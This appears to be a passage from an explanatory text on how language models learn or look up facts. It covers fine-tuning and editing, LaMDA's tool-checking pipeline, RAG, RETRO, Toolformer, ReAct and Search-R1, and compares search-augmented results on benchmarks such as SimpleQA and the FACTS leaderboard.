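Failed updates don't fully explain the low scores in the last column. The unedited Llama model got 9.2% of its harder questions right, and many of those questions required obscure facts, such as the names of Starmer's siblings. In Shi's fairer baseline, Qwen could answer 54% of the corresponding two-step questions using its original facts, so fine-tuning still left a large gap.

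Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model can name the new country, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, it often names the old country's head of state or answers "Japan". Shi replaced the model's internal state at the words describing the person's country with its state when it reads the new country's name in a plain sentence. In Qwen, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could therefore get from a country to its head of state, but fine-tuning had stored the new country in a form that this second step couldn't use. A training method that corrects this problem raised accuracy on the two-step questions from 30% to 71%.

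The models had to answer these questions without writing out their reasoning. A model that first writes "Japan" has the word in its context, which should make the second step easier.

Training on many varied documents also helps a model apply a new fact more widely. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the others here. To teach it a single fact, they trained it on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. After being taught the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and changed its estimates of bakery maintenance costs. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME, generally failed to produce such changes.

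### Training compared with looking things up

Retrieval is faster than continued pretraining for recent news. A search tool can supply a page as soon as the page is in its index, while continued pretraining requires new data, a training run and tests. Updating the model on each document as it arrives would be quicker, but this approach made Lazaridou and colleagues' model worse at older text.

For a single fact, retrieval also takes far less compute than training on 80,000 documents. Liu and colleagues compared their best editing method with putting the new sentence in the prompt. Both methods answered 22.4% of questions correctly when the answer required another reasoning step. When the sentence contained the answer, editing scored 75.7% and prompting 36.7%, so this small model was poor at using text it was given. But retrieval requires a search and extra text in the context for every question,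 so training once could take less compute for knowledge that millions of questions depend on.

Putting new facts in the context doesn't make a model forget old ones, because its weights stay the same. *MeMo* (2026) keeps this advantage by training a separate model on the new material and letting the main model query it. Unlike with many kinds of search, the computation needed for a query doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

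Training a model on a fact doesn't give it a source to show, so a user who sees only the answer has no page to check. The oven example also shows that training can work just as well when the fact is false. If a retrieved page is wrong, its owner can correct it or the search tool can drop it, but to remove the same error from the weights, the developer has to train or edit the model again, with the same risk to everything else it has learned.

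## How LaMDA learned to check its answers with tools

A model that looks facts up while answering can use a page published yesterday and link to it. LaMDA, a family of dialogue models that Google presented in January 2022, first drafts a reply without tools and then checks it. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to rewrite the draft using the results. Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, ran on LaMDA at its announcement in February 2023.

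The largest LaMDA model has 137 billion weights. Its pretraining collection contained 1.56 trillion words, and half of the data came from conversations on public forums. Fine-tuning then had two stages. The first was meant to improve conversation and safety, and involved no tools. The model learned to generate several candidate replies, discard those it scored as unsafe, and pick the one with the highest value of

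3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human raters would give the reply that label. The second stage taught the model to check its drafts with tools.

### The toolset

The toolset takes one string of text and returns a list of strings. Thoppilan and colleagues give an example for each tool:

| String sent | Tool that can handle it | List returned |
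|---|---|---|
| 135+7721 | Calculator | 7856 |
| hello in French | Translator | Bonjour |
| How old is Rafael Nadal? | Information retrieval system | Rafael Nadal / Age / 35 |

The software tries every string on all three tools, so the model only has to write a suitable query and doesn't have to choose a tool. A tool that can't interpret the string returns an empty list. The software then joins the lists, with the calculator's output first and the retrieval system's last.

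The retrieval system can return a stored fact, such as Nadal's age, or a snippet from the open web with the page's address. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that these snippets are only one or two sentences long. LaMDA therefore never receives the rest of the page, even if the next paragraph qualifies or contradicts the snippet.

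### From a draft to an answer

The part of the process that uses the tools is called research, and the same model carries it out. Suppose that a user asks about the tennis player Rafael Nadal, and the draft reply is "He is 31 years old right now". Fine-tuning teaches the model two tasks for dealing with such a draft:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | The conversation and the draft | "TS, Rafael Nadal's age" |
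| Use the result | The conversation, the draft, the query and the snippet "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" | "User, He is 35 years old right now" |

The first word of the output determines where the software sends the rest. Text after "TS", short for toolset, goes to the tools as a query, and text after "User" goes to the person as the reply. In the second task, the model can also write another query, such as "TS, Rafael Nadal's favorite song". The loop continues until the model writes "User" or reaches the operator's limit on queries.

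Nadal turned 35 in June 2021, so he was 31 until June 2018. A model could easily have learned that age from old sports reports. The search result corrects only this reply, so the draft would probably repeat the mistake the next time someone asked.

In a second example, LaMDA was limited to four queries. One of its developers asked what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist born in New Zealand. The draft included praise for her work and the claim that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That is very unlikely, because Miró's career began in 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s.

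The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The first result was a snippet from the National Gallery of Australia about Gascoigne's late start as an artist. The model repeated the query, which made the toolset return the second-ranked snippet, from the same page. This snippet was about Gascoigne's practice of avant-garde ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The final reply no longer mentioned Miró. It called Gascoigne's life inspiring, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the gallery's page.

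The model dropped the claim about Miró because the results didn't support it, though neither snippet contradicted it. It might have dropped a true but obscure claim for the same reason. It also replaced the Miró claim with a different fact instead of correcting it. That works well in casual conversation but would be less useful to someone who had asked whether Gascoigne influenced Miró.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) measured how often this kind of replacement happens. They used LaMDA's research step to check finished passages, including some by PaLM, another Google model. Raters then judged how many sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported and whether the new version completely kept the original's intent.

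| Passages | Supported before | Supported after | Intent fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 15.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% |
| LaMDA's replies in conversations | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% |

Support rose by 11 or 12 percentage points each time, but most of the new versions no longer fully served the original's purpose. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the wrong year for its report. LaMDA's version left out the name and the year and gave the commission's recommended minimum salary instead.

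Gao and colleagues' system, RARR, edits a passage only when it detects a conflict with the evidence. It kept the intent of at least 90% of the passages, while support rose by 7 to 15 points. Gao and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because LaMDA's training did not reward preserving a text. For the two sets of PaLM passages, they also had to invent a user's message for LaMDA to reply to, "Tell me something interesting," which may have encouraged it to change the subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because LaMDA kept the intent least often in the real conversations, which didn't need an invented message.

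### Training on people's searches

LaMDA learned to research by imitating crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset, so they collected 4,000 conversations, totaling 40,000 turns, in which crowdworkers checked and corrected LaMDA's statements. Some chatted with the model themselves, and others reviewed earlier conversations.

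For each statement, the crowdworker considered three questions:

1. Does it contain a claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about something other than the character that LaMDA is playing?
3. Does it go beyond common sense?

If any answer was no, the crowdworker marked the statement as good. For example, "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source, but a claim about Julius Caesar's date of birth does. If all three answers were yes, the crowdworker looked the claim up and could then rewrite the statement, adding web addresses for anything taken from the open web.

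The crowdworkers used the same text interface to the toolset that LaMDA uses when it answers, so a record of their work already has the form that the model must learn. Their searches provide examples of the first fine-tuning task, and their rewritten statements of the second. In another 1,000 conversations, with 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect. The model learned from these labels to rank its candidates.

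One weakness is that the model also learned which claims not to check. If three crowdworkers all believed they knew a claim to be true, Thoppilan and colleagues treated it as common knowledge and did not look it up. A popular misconception, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, could therefore go unchecked. The developers did little to compare crowdworkers' judgements with those of experts.

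### Three measures, with an example

Thoppilan and colleagues score whole replies, not individual claims. Suppose a model gives N replies, of which C contain claims about the outside world, and authoritative sources support the claims in S of them. Then

groundedness = S / C

informativeness = S / N

The third measure, citation accuracy, leaves out the K replies whose claims are well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs. If L of the remaining replies cite a web address,

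citation accuracy = L / (C − K)

Here are ten invented replies:

| Reply | Claim about the world? | Supported? | Link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. That's a great idea! | No | – | – |
| 2. What kind of music do you like? | No | – | – |
| 3. I baked three cakes last week. | No | – | – |
| 4. Horses have four legs. | Yes, well known | Yes | No |
| 5. Edmund Hillary was 33 when he climbed Everest. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
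| 6. Rafael Nadal won the French Open in 2020. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The Space Needle went up for the 1962 World's Fair. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Rosalie Gascoigne was born in Auckland. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9. Gascoigne inspired Miró. | Yes | No | No |
| 10. Yuri Gagarin brought back rocks from the Moon. | Yes | No | Yes |

Seven replies contain claims, and five of those have support, so groundedness is 5/7, or 71%, and informativeness is 5/10, or 50%. If we leave out the reply about horses, four of the remaining six have a link, so citation accuracy is 67%. This counts the link in reply 10, because the definition requires only that a reply cite its source. A strict rater who rejected that link would get 50%.

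A model could get a high groundedness score by making very few claims. If it replaced replies 8, 9 and 10 with small talk, groundedness would rise to 100% while informativeness would fall to 40%, so the two figures are more useful together. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives C/N, the share of replies that contain any claim.

### Results on 784 turns

The test conversations come from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a collection that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built at Facebook. In each conversation, one person who could read passages from Wikipedia told a curious partner about a topic. The 1,365 topics include Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. For 784 turns, Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA the earlier part of a conversation and had it write the next reply. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority judgment counted.

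LaMDA's groundedness was 73.2% and its citation accuracy 65%. Groundedness rose with model size, both before and after fine-tuning:

| Groundedness | 2 billion weights | 8 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.0% | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Full LaMDA, with tools | 53.0% | 64.6% | 73.2% |

The 8-billion-weight LaMDA did better than a pretrained model with 17 times as many weights. Size still matters with tools, however, because the gap between the smallest and largest models is wider after fine-tuning (20.2 points) than before (12.9). Larger models may be better at writing queries and using the results, as well as at remembering facts.

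These comparisons overstate the tools' effect, because full LaMDA also went through a first stage of fine-tuning for quality and safety. The paper gives separate results for that stage only for the largest model. In the next table, the last two columns are calculated from the published groundedness and informativeness scores.

| Model with 137 billion weights | Groundedness | Replies with supported claims (informativeness) | Replies with unsupported claims | Replies with no claims |
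|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30% | 29% |
| After quality and safety training | 67.9% | 50.5% | 24% | 26% |
| Full LaMDA, with tools | 73.2% | 62.3% | 23% | 15% |

About two thirds of the gain in groundedness came before the model had any tools. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers who judged whether replies were sensible were told to reject anything "factually wrong". Being sensible counts three times as much as the other qualities when the model picks a reply, so the first stage already favoured correct replies.

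The tool stage raised groundedness by 5.3 points, just more than chance could plausibly produce in a sample of this size. The share of replies with supported claims rose much more clearly, by 11.8 points, but the share of replies with unsupported claims fell only from 24% to 23%. On this test, tools mainly led LaMDA to give more supported information and less small talk.

The tool stage did not make conversation noticeably worse. The share of sensible replies fell from 92.8% to 92.3%, while the scores for specificity, interestingness and safety rose slightly. Thoppilan and colleagues placed the research step after the model drafts a reply partly to protect earlier gains on these measures.

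The LaMDA team also asked crowdworkers to write grounded and informative replies to a sample of the test conversations. LaMDA's replies were more informative than those of crowdworkers without a search tool, but far less grounded and informative than those of crowdworkers with one. The crowdworkers had little training and no special reward for good answers, so a careful researcher would probably have beaten LaMDA by more. LaMDA could search too, so the gap can't be due only to a lack of access to information.

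### Why not a larger or constantly retrained model?

Thoppilan and colleagues considered two alternatives to tools. A larger model could memorise more of its training text, but the answers to some questions change over time. Their examples are "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and "What time is it in California?" Developers could instead keep training the model on new text, but users may ask about anything people know, and it may be hard to get enough data and a large enough model to cover it all.

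The question about California is the clearest case for a tool, because a model's fixed weights can't contain the current time. Nadal's age is a weaker example, since his date of birth and today's date are enough to calculate it.

The results show that size does help with facts that don't change. Between 8 billion and 137 billion weights, the pretrained model's groundedness rose by 10.8 points, twice the gain from the tool stage. Informativeness rose by 11.8 points, the same as in the tool stage. Some of this improvement may come from longer training, because the largest model trained for 3 million steps and the other two for only about half a million. But pretraining the largest model took 1,024 chips for 57.7 days, about 600 times the chip time of fine-tuning it, which took 64 chips for 36 hours.

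The test provides little evidence about facts that change, which were the main reason for using tools. Its conversations date from 2018 and cover subjects such as Gouda cheese, and an eighth of LaMDA's pretraining data was English Wikipedia. The test set wasn't designed around recent events, though Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) describe it as especially difficult by design in *LaMDA*, a Google blog post about the project. The evidence on changing facts comes from a few selected conversations. In one, LaMDA gave the correct price of Ford shares that day. In another, when asked about recent deaths on Mount Everest, it gave a figure of 11 for 2019 and linked to Wikipedia.

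Thoppilan and colleagues argued against constant retraining but didn't test their argument by training a version of LaMDA on new text for comparison. Later work on replay has made such updates less damaging and reduced the compute they need.

### Where the checking fails

Thoppilan and colleagues write that their progress "has been limited to simple questions of fact". One user asked LaMDA to add 1,736,271 and 284,617,183, and it gave the correct sum, 286,353,454. The user then asked how many of 184,624 apples would be left after giving 18,371 to Ben. LaMDA answered 164,292, but the correct number is 166,253. When the user rephrased the question, LaMDA answered "You have 6 apples left" and linked to a homework website.

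The calculator could have done this subtraction only if it received an expression like "184624−18371". The model had to turn a word problem about apples into that expression, and it probably sent the words of the problem instead. The link suggests that the second answer came from an unrelated web page about apples.

LaMDA can also check one reply properly and then contradict it in a later one. When a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, LaMDA replied that there was no evidence he had landed there, and cited a history website. It repeated this when the user asked again. A few turns later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA answered that he had brought back rock samples from the Moon.

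Playing a character adds another difficulty, because the model has to separate invention from fact. A model speaking as Mount Everest, for example, can make up the mountain's feelings about climbers but not the number who died. Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA play Everest by starting the conversation with a greeting from the mountain. Crowdworkers rated 65% of its replies as helpful, meaning correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model. However, about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that the crowdworkers couldn't trace to a known source.

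### Support and truth

Cheng and Thoppilan describe grounding as a way to let users judge a reply by the reliability of its source, but the groundedness score measured something slightly different. Raters had to verify every claim with a search tool and say whether each reply was "factually correct". They were to answer no if any information went against the general consensus in the search results.

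The raters ran their own searches, so a reply could pass even if LaMDA had looked nothing up. This is how the pretrained model could score 57.9% without tools. A correct statement from memory counts the same as one from a retrieved page, so the 73.2% figure doesn't show how often LaMDA's own sources supported what it wrote.

Relying on consensus also means a widespread error can count as grounded, while a correct claim that few websites repeat may not. Menick and colleagues found a similar gap between support and truth with GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with exact quotations from web pages. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported, but it showed no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. A quotation can support an answer even if it comes from a page about a fictional world.

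## Other ways to connect a model to outside knowledge

LaMDA retrieves evidence after drafting a reply. Other systems add evidence before they generate the first word, inside the layers of the network, or partway through an answer. The timing affects which mistakes the evidence can prevent.

### Before the model writes

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, finds passages first and then has a model write with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The retriever gives a passage more weight the better the two vectors match:

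p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

It keeps the best five or ten passages. A generator, a language model with 400 million weights, then takes the question with one passage at a time and computes the probability of an answer y. The system adds up the results, weighted by passage:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Suppose the retriever keeps two passages, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The generator gives the answer "Wellington" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second. The total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If the weights were swapped, it would be 0.34.

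A variant does this sum at every token, so one answer can combine several passages. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the system writes a quiz clue about Hemingway using one passage that mentions *A Farewell to Arms* and another that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. Suppose each title is one token, the passages have equal weight, and each passage gives its own title a probability of 0.9 and the other title 0.1. Summing over whole clues gives a clue with both titles a probability of 0.09, while summing at each token gives it 0.25. The real generator needed the passages only to begin each title, and once it had written "The Sun", it could finish from its weights.

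On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG answered 44.5% correctly. T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion weights, managed 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. They asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018:

| Edition of Wikipedia | Correct about 2016 leaders | Correct about 2018 leaders |
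|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both rows. Swapping the documents changed the model's answers with much less work than continued pretraining or model editing would take, at least for facts that fit in a short passage.

RAG can therefore correct missing and outdated facts, provided the retriever finds the right passage the first time. It can't search again if that passage contains only half the answer. It also doesn't force the generator to use the retrieved passages. When none of them contained the answer, RAG still correctly answered 11.8% of these questions in the Natural Questions dataset, while a system that only copies from passages would have answered none. This ability is useful, but it means that a RAG system's answer may not be based on the passages it retrieved.

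Today the name usually refers to a simpler method. Software puts the passages in the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer once, with no weighted sum.

### Inside the network

DeepMind's RETRO retrieves again and again as the text grows, and feeds the results into the middle layers of the model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, describe three steps:

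1. The software divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks and takes each one together with the 64 tokens that follow it in its original document.
3. A small network encodes these finds, and some layers of the main model combine them with its own internal state while it predicts the next chunk.

The tokens that follow a similar passage are useful because they show how that text continued. The database held up to 1.75 trillion tokens and occupied 93 terabytes, but searching it took only about 10 milliseconds.

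RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, answered 45.5% of the Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a closed-book model of about the same size. RAG had scored only one point lower with a far smaller generator, so feeding retrieved text into the model's layers had no obvious advantage for answering questions. Fusion-in-Decoder, which also reads retrieved passages, scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO relied too little on the retrieved text.

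Some of RETRO's gains came from copying. On a set of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 3.92, against 22.96 for a model without retrieval, partly because its database contained text that overlapped with those articles.

Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that an operator could keep RETRO current by updating its database, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining. Swapping Wikipedia editions in RAG provides more direct evidence for this idea. RETRO's main limitation is that it searches on a fixed schedule. The query is always the last 64 tokens, so the model cannot search for a particular fact.

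*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that uses retrieval only during training. One copy of a model receives retrieved passages, and a second copy does not. A memory module learns to shift the second copy's next-token scores towards those of the first. The model can then answer users without a search. The module turns 21% fewer of the model's correct answers into wrong ones than a memory trained to imitate a retriever. However, the method again stores the facts in weights.

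### While the model writes

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 with a text-only browser. It wrote commands to search the web, open links, scroll, and save quotations, and then composed an answer from the quotations. It learned first by imitating people who used the same browser, and then from people's choices between pairs of answers. Unlike RAG, it could reword a search that returned poor results. But people judged the answers by how well written they were and whether the quotations supported them, so an answer based on a convincing quotation from an unreliable page could still get a good rating.

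Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned where in a text a tool would help, without people marking the places. A language model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them. A call stayed in the training data only if its result made the words after it easier to predict:

min(L(no call), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

L is the loss on the following words, which is lower when the model predicts them better, and τ is a threshold. For example, in the invented sentence "The museum sold 184 of its 230 tickets, or 80%," suppose the loss on the last part is 2.5 with no call, 2.4 with the call "184/230" but no result, and 0.3 with both the call and its result, 0.8. The improvement is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, which is above a threshold of 1, so the software keeps the call. A search for the museum's address might improve the loss by only 0.1, so the software would discard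 it. Fine-tuning on the calls that were kept then taught the model to write such calls itself.

The rule favors results that agree with the training text, even when the text is wrong. If the sentence had wrongly given the share as 75%, the correct result would have made "75%" harder to predict, so the software would have discarded the calculation. Toolformer also couldn't use the result of one call to write the next.

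ReAct (2022), from researchers at Princeton and Google, made that possible without any training. Its prompt contains a few worked examples in which the model writes a thought, then an action such as a search, and then receives the result before writing its next thought. The benefit is easiest to see on a question with several steps, such as this one from Cheng and colleagues' search test: which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first? Searching once with the question's wording would probably return pages about the television series. A model using ReAct can find the creator's name, David Chase, search for his films, compare the dates and answer *Grave of the Vampire*. If it gets the name wrong, though, every later search will be about the wrong person.

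### After a draft

Checking a finished draft, as LaMDA and RARR do, can catch claims that an earlier search would not have covered. The claim that Gascoigne inspired Miró first appeared in LaMDA's draft, so a search based on the user's question would not have targeted it. RARR can also check text written by any model or person, because it needs only the text itself.

This design is poor at repairing omissions. If a draft about German tenancy law leaves out the 2025 change, it has no sentence about the change to check. Revision also works badly when the whole draft rests on a mistake, because correcting the mistaken sentence leaves the argument built on it in place.

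### Training a model to search by trial and error

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, because a current assistant can search, read, search again and run code before it answers. For example, OpenAI offers web search and file search as built-in tools for GPT-6 Astra. The loop of searching and reading has changed little, and *QREF* (2026), a paper on improving search agents, tests two that still work in the style of ReAct. But training has shifted towards reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that earlier methods often needed good demonstrations, which are hard to collect in large numbers.

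Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, published a complete method of this kind. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training repeats these steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to put a query between two special markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two others. It gives no advice on how to search well.
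2. When the model closes a query, the software pauses it, runs the search and adds the three best passages to the text.
3. The model continues from the longer text. It can search for the next fact, try other words or answer. If it produces neither a proper query nor an answer, the software adds a sentence telling it to rethink. There is a limit on the number of turns.
4. The software compares the final answer with the correct one. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
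5. The training algorithm makes the model's choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

One of the two algorithms Jin and colleagues tried illustrates the fifth step. The model attempts each question several times, and the average reward serves as the baseline. If two of five attempts succeed, the average is 0.4, so a successful attempt scores 0.6 above the baseline and a failed one 0.4 below. Every query in a successful attempt gets a share of the credit, even if it was useless, but over many questions useful habits should appear more often in successful attempts.

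Each attempt includes retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues exclude those tokens from the training update, because otherwise training would also change how likely the model is to produce such passages itself. The 7-billion-weight model's average score was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

During about the first 100 training steps, the model mostly dropped filler words. After that, it searched more often and its rewards rose substantially. The next table gives the share of exact matches on seven question sets. The first two columns are averages of the published scores.

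| Qwen 2.5 7B | Three sets of general questions | Four sets of multi-step questions | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| One retrieval, no extra training | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the improvement over single retrieval, which is largest on multi-step questions. But the single-retrieval system was not trained on these kinds of questions, so that comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of being able to search. The third row is a fairer baseline. The same model, trained on the same questions without search, scored 27.6%, so the ability to search accounts for about 15 points.

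The reward is 0 for "I don't know", which encourages guessing, the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise in ordinary tests. The reward also doesn't depend on where an answer came from, so a model that runs a useless search and then answers correctly from memory gets the same 1 as a model that found the answer on a page.

### What a calculator corrects

Search helps with facts that somebody has written down, but most calculations have no web page that gives the answer. A page about a similar calculation gives a different answer, so finding it doesn't help and may do harm. RETRO provides some evidence of this. Retrieval improved its predictions on most parts of a large mixed collection of text, but not on the mathematics problems, where Borgeaud and colleagues suspect the retrieved chunks were unhelpful.

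A calculator and a code interpreter, which runs short programs that the model writes, both work out results by fixed rules. They remove errors in processing facts, whereas search removes errors in the facts themselves. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by classing 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination.

One of Cheng and colleagues' questions requires both search and a calculator. The task is to add the birth years of three Olympic boxers, who are identified only by their nationalities and contests. Search can supply the years, and a calculator can add them to get 5821. If search returns one year that is off by one, the calculator will add correctly but still give 5820 or 5822. If the model has the right years but makes a mistake adding them without the calculator, more searching won't help.

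Running code also prevents some mistakes that look like gaps in knowledge. A one-line program can check each letter of "DEEPSEEK" and find one D, regardless of how the model's tokens split the word. The model still has to write the correct program or expression, and LaMDA probably failed at this step in the apples example.

### SimpleQA with and without search

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. Kalai and colleagues used it in their experiments on guessing. The closed-book scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The search scores come from OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) for GPT-4o and from Fan and colleagues for GPT-5.

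| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 90% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 55% | 95.1% |

The GPT-4o row doesn't compare identical models, because the search version had its own fine-tuning and OpenAI measured the two several months apart. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored below 40% on SimpleQA when the benchmark first appeared. A gap of 40 points or more is still far too large for the differences in fine-tuning and timing to explain. Model size also mattered less with search, since the smaller GPT-4o mini reached 88%.

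Systems have little room left to improve on this test. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so a perfect system might score only about 97%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers, near-duplicates and an uneven choice of topics, so they reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

SimpleQA probably exaggerates how much search helps with ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues picked questions that were hard for GPT-4, which lowers closed-book scores but doesn't necessarily make the answers harder to find online. Search engines also find short answers with one correct form most easily. In Fan and colleagues' own test, which uses longer conversations, about 30% of the claims by the best system with search still lacked support.

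### The FACTS leaderboard

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the FACTS leaderboard on 9 December 2025. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, keeps some of the questions private and runs the tests. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and five open models had failed every one of them. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps to answer, and every model uses the same search engine, Brave.

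| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 4.5 |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 4.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 3.3 |

The two scores come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. If it did, search would raise GPT-5 mini's score by 52 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than one.

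Comparing models within each column is safer, and it suggests that remembering facts and finding them are separate skills. GPT-5 mini is 47 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book questions but 4 points ahead on the search questions. Part of that reversal may be because Cheng and colleagues removed some questions from the search set that Gemini models could answer, with or without search. This could put other Gemini models at a disadvantage, although Gemini 3 Pro still scored highest on the search questions.

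Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly after searching, because models can decline to answer. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 17% of the search questions and answered about 10% wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in accuracy, declined only 4% and answered about 12% wrongly.

Cheng and colleagues report one comparison of models with and without search on the same questions. They took simple questions and disguised the main subject, turning "the birthplace of John Lennon" into "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these questions without search and 38% with it. This 8-point gain is much smaller than the gains on SimpleQA, but the models were older and had to work out whom each question was about before they could look anything up.

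Later models have improved on the December scores. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both parts, with 78.9% on the closed-book questions and 85.6% on the search questions.

Progress has been faster on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that demand long searches for scattered and well-hidden evidence. *SearchArt* (July 2026) lists scores of 54.9% for GPT-5, 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models remain far behind, even after training of the kind Jin and colleagues describe. *CAFE* (2026) reports that practice in searching raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 4.4% to 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *SearchArt* lists 70.1% for GPT-5 on that version. The scoring may differ somewhat between the two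 papers, but a search loop and a reward for right answers evidently don't make a small model good at long searches.

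## How a model decides when to look something up

A model that has a search tool may still answer from memory. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 named things that had come up in real chats. When the models could choose whether to search the web, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral Small 3.1 never did. Making Mistral search every time raised its factual accuracy score from 0.70 to 0.83 out of 1.

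### When a search is worth its cost

A search takes time and money, so it makes sense only if the expected benefit is larger than the cost:

(p_search − p_memory) × V > C

Here p_search is the chance of a right answer with a search, p_memory is the chance without a search, V is the value of a right answer, and C is the cost of searching. *ToolGate* (2026) traces this view of tool calls to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

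Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs 1 cent. The search then has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Question | Right from memory | Right with search | Expected benefit | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.04 cents | No |
| What is the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | 5% | 85% | 16 cents | Yes |

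The decision also depends on the stakes. If a right answer were worth $20, even the 0.2-point gain on the first question would justify a search. The rule counts a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". Where errors do harm, the rule should instead replace the two chances with expected scores that include a penalty for wrong answers.

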